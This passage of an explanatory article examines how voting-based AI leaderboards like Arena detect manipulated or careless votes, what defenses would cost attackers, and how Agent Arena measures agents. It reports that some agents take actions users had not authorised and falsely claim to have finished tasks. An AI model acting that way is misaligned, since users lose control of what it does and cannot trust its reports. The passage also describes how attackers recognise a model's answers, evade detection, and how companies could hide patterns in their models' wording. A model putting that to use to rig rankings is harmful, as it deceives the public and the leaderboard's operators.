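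| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

When two models are evenly matched, a user who votes by coin flip can't be flagged. Even a user who chose the second model every time would add only 1.4 per vote. Coin flips come close to the threshold in the last row, where the second model is far weaker. But over many battles, the weaker model will be listed first about as often as second.

The test can also miss tie votes. If 30% of past votes on a pair were ties and 35% went to each model, another tie has a p-value of 0.65 and adds 0.9 to M. Under those assumptions, M would have stayed well below the threshold for the 100 ties that Zhao and colleagues cast with a program.

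The version of the test that the researchers used may not have these faults. It would be hard to catch 13 of 25 abnormal users with a formula that ignores every vote for the first model, so they may have used one that could detect unusual votes in both directions. An early version of the site's released rating code doesn't show which version they used, because it has no test for abnormal users.

Testing both directions would catch the Granite voter whichever model the data listed first. It would not catch people who vote at random between equally good models, because honest votes also split evenly there, or people who always choose the longer answer, because they tend to agree with the majority. The test measures how far a user departs from other voters, so it can't detect a bad habit that most of them share.

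### Defenses against directed votes

The researchers behind *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* judged defenses by how much they would cost an attacker. They don't think a site can stop a rich attacker completely, since one could hire many people to cast votes that look legitimate. Their formula for the cost of an attack is:

total cost = accounts needed × price of an account + actions × price of an action + cost of learning to recognize the model

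An action is a prompt or a vote. With no defenses, an attacker needs only one account and actions are almost free, so nearly all of the cost is the last item, about $440. Arena has always had some defenses, so this was never the actual cost of an attack.

The researchers regard compulsory logins as the most effective way to make accounts harder for attackers to acquire. An attacker would need a separate email address, social media profile or phone number for each account, while an honest visitor usually already has one of these. But people may use the site differently if they aren't anonymous. For example, someone might not ask about an embarrassing illness, and the ranking would then reflect less of how models handle such questions.

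Limiting the number of votes per account forces an attacker to buy more accounts. The researchers suggest basing the limit on how many votes ordinary users cast, for instance on the median. Up to half of honest users cast more than the median, so a limit set there would discard many good votes, particularly from the frequent voters whose reliability is easiest to estimate. A higher limit would discard fewer good votes, but an attacker would need to buy fewer accounts.

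A site can also make each action more expensive for attackers, for example by requiring CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out programs. Attackers can pay services to solve them, but they pay for each one. The puzzles also take honest voters' time, and some may skip the vote.

Requiring fresh prompts could cost an attacker much more. The attackers in the study learned to recognize a model by collecting many answers to one particular prompt. If the site ignored or discounted prompts that it had seen before, they would have to repeat this for every new prompt, at about $2.20 each. The total depends heavily on a detail that the paper leaves open, which is whether a prompt counts as used when someone enters it or only when someone votes on it:

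| Goal | New prompt for every vote | New prompt for every battle |
|---|---|---|
| Push the leader down to second place | $1,200 | $77,000 |
| Lift the fifth model to first place | $6,900 | $453,000 |

Under the looser rule, the attacker can keep entering the same prompt until the target model appears, and then vote once. Arena's deduplication is looser still, because it affects only the most common prompts and keeps some votes on those. A strict rule would discard honest users' votes on ordinary questions that someone else had already asked.

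Fresh prompts are also a weak defense against AI companies, which could recognize their own models' answers to any prompt. A company could record every answer its model gives and look up the ones that appear on Arena, or hide a statistical pattern in the model's wording that only the company can detect.

### Catching attackers by their other votes

Attackers who want to look normal also have to vote in battles that don't involve their model. The paper's likelihood test is meant to catch them in those battles. It calculates how probable a user's whole series of votes would be for an ordinary voter, then simulates many ordinary voters and counts how many produce a series at least as improbable. If fewer than 1% do, it flags the user.

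This test is not as lenient as Fisher's method because it compares a user's votes with simulated votes instead of a theoretical threshold. A user who sided with a 30% minority ten times in a row would fall far outside the range of the simulated voters.

In the researchers' experiments, the test could identify attackers who always backed their own model and voted at random in other battles. Attackers could easily avoid detection by looking up the two models' scores in the public ranking and favoring the higher-scoring one about as often as an ordinary voter would.

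To catch attackers who imitate the public scores, the researchers propose that the site add a small amount of random noise to the scores it publishes and keep the true ones secret. Honest voters would still judge the answers, while attackers would copy the errors in the published scores. The site could then check whether a user's votes fit the published scores better than the true ones.

Adding more noise to the published scores helps the method catch more attackers but makes the ranking less accurate. A rough calculation suggests that the loss of accuracy would be large among the top models. Suppose the published scores show two equal models 20 points apart. An attacker who imitates the published scores would choose the supposedly better model 53% of the time, compared with 50% for honest voters, and it would take about 3,000 votes to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. If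 the false gap were 100 points, about 125 votes would be enough. But in November 2026 only 20 points separated first place from fifth, so enough noise to expose an attacker quickly would also scramble the order of the top models.

That would be a serious drawback for a site whose main product is the ranking. Bettors would win or lose money because of noise, and a company could lose first place even though no model had improved. Arena's changelog does not mention such a measure.

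The likelihood test would have the same weaknesses in detecting careless voters as other methods that compare people with the crowd. It needs many votes from each person and misses habits that most voters share.

### Choosing different voters

Filters can only remove votes after people have cast them. Zhao and colleagues ask whether an open site like Arena can be made reliable without giving up its large number of users. One alternative is to recruit a smaller group and keep track of who they are. Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, does this for HUMAINE, its ranking of AI models.

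The operator of a recruited panel can pay people for reading time, collect many votes from each person, and include a few comparisons with known answers to see who is paying attention. The panel can also resemble the general public more closely than Arena's self-selected visitors do. But paid participants may be judging questions they don't care about, and those who earn a fixed amount per task have a reason to finish quickly.

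Yupp, a site founded in 2024, combined the two approaches by letting anyone compare models and rewarding people for their feedback. According to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), a Chinese news report, it attracted more than 1.3 million users and some AI labs as paying customers, but announced on 31 March 2026 that it would shut down because demand wasn't strong enough. We can't infer from the shutdown how carefully its users voted.

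Arena has narrowed who may vote in one case, its video ranking. Voting originally took place on Discord, a chat service, where people could vote on videos that someone else had requested. Arena published one ranking based on all the votes and another based only on votes by the person who wrote the prompt. In March 2026 it moved the voting to its own site and restricted it to that person, who knows best what the video was supposed to show. Comparing the two earlier rankings could show whether prompt writers judged differently from other voters, but Arena doesn't compare them in its changelog.

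There is little direct evidence that any of these arrangements makes people read more carefully. Voters on BigCodeArena, where the researchers recruited and briefed programmers, agreed well with the experts, but they could also run the code. Scale AI's verified voters still favored long answers, and the paid judges in the experiments on misleading answers accepted many wrong ones.

### Asking for more than a vote

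A site could instead ask its existing voters how confident they were. The Decoder reported that suggestion from the researchers who had found that deleting two votes could change the leader. They also suggested that human reviewers could check the ratings. One of them, Broderick, said that perhaps the people behind odd votes "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

A confidence rating would help with close calls, such as a choice between two equally good poems, because a site could give those votes less weight. It would help less when the voter has missed an error, because someone who believes that a round cake pan holds as much as a much larger rectangular one may be completely confident.

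Zhao and colleagues suggest asking for written reasons, which would show more about how carefully people read. A voter who writes that one answer "uses the wrong pan size" has evidently read it. But the people most willing to write a reason are probably those who already read carefully, so a site that required one might raise the average quality of its votes by losing the other voters. To find out whether asking for reasons changes how people read, the site would need to ask a random half of its users for them. Someone who hasn't read anything could also have a chatbot write a plausible reason.

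Agent Arena, the ranking of agents that Arena launched in June 2026, relies less on people's stated opinions and more on what they do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. These measures require no extra effort from users, since someone who needs a working spreadsheet already has a reason to look at it.

Some of the measures need no human judgement of the result. One counts how often a model's commands to the computer fail. In October 2026 Arena added an index of more serious failures, including actions the user hadn't authorized and false claims to have finished a task. Users often miss these failures because a model that falsely reports success gives them no obvious reason to check.

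Automatic measures can be wrong in other ways, and Arena has already corrected two of them. Its original measure of failed commands counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed errors that other commands had hidden. It also scored only how fast a model recovered from a failure, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena now uses an AI model to judge each command and counts failures per command, which changed many models' positions. The measure of how well models respond to correction had a similar flaw. Since September, it has covered every reply that can be judged, including those that needed no correction.

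Both faults were in Arena's definitions, and the company could fix them by recalculating the scores from the recorded sessions. It can't correct a careless vote this way, because the record doesn't show how the voter would have voted after reading both answers.
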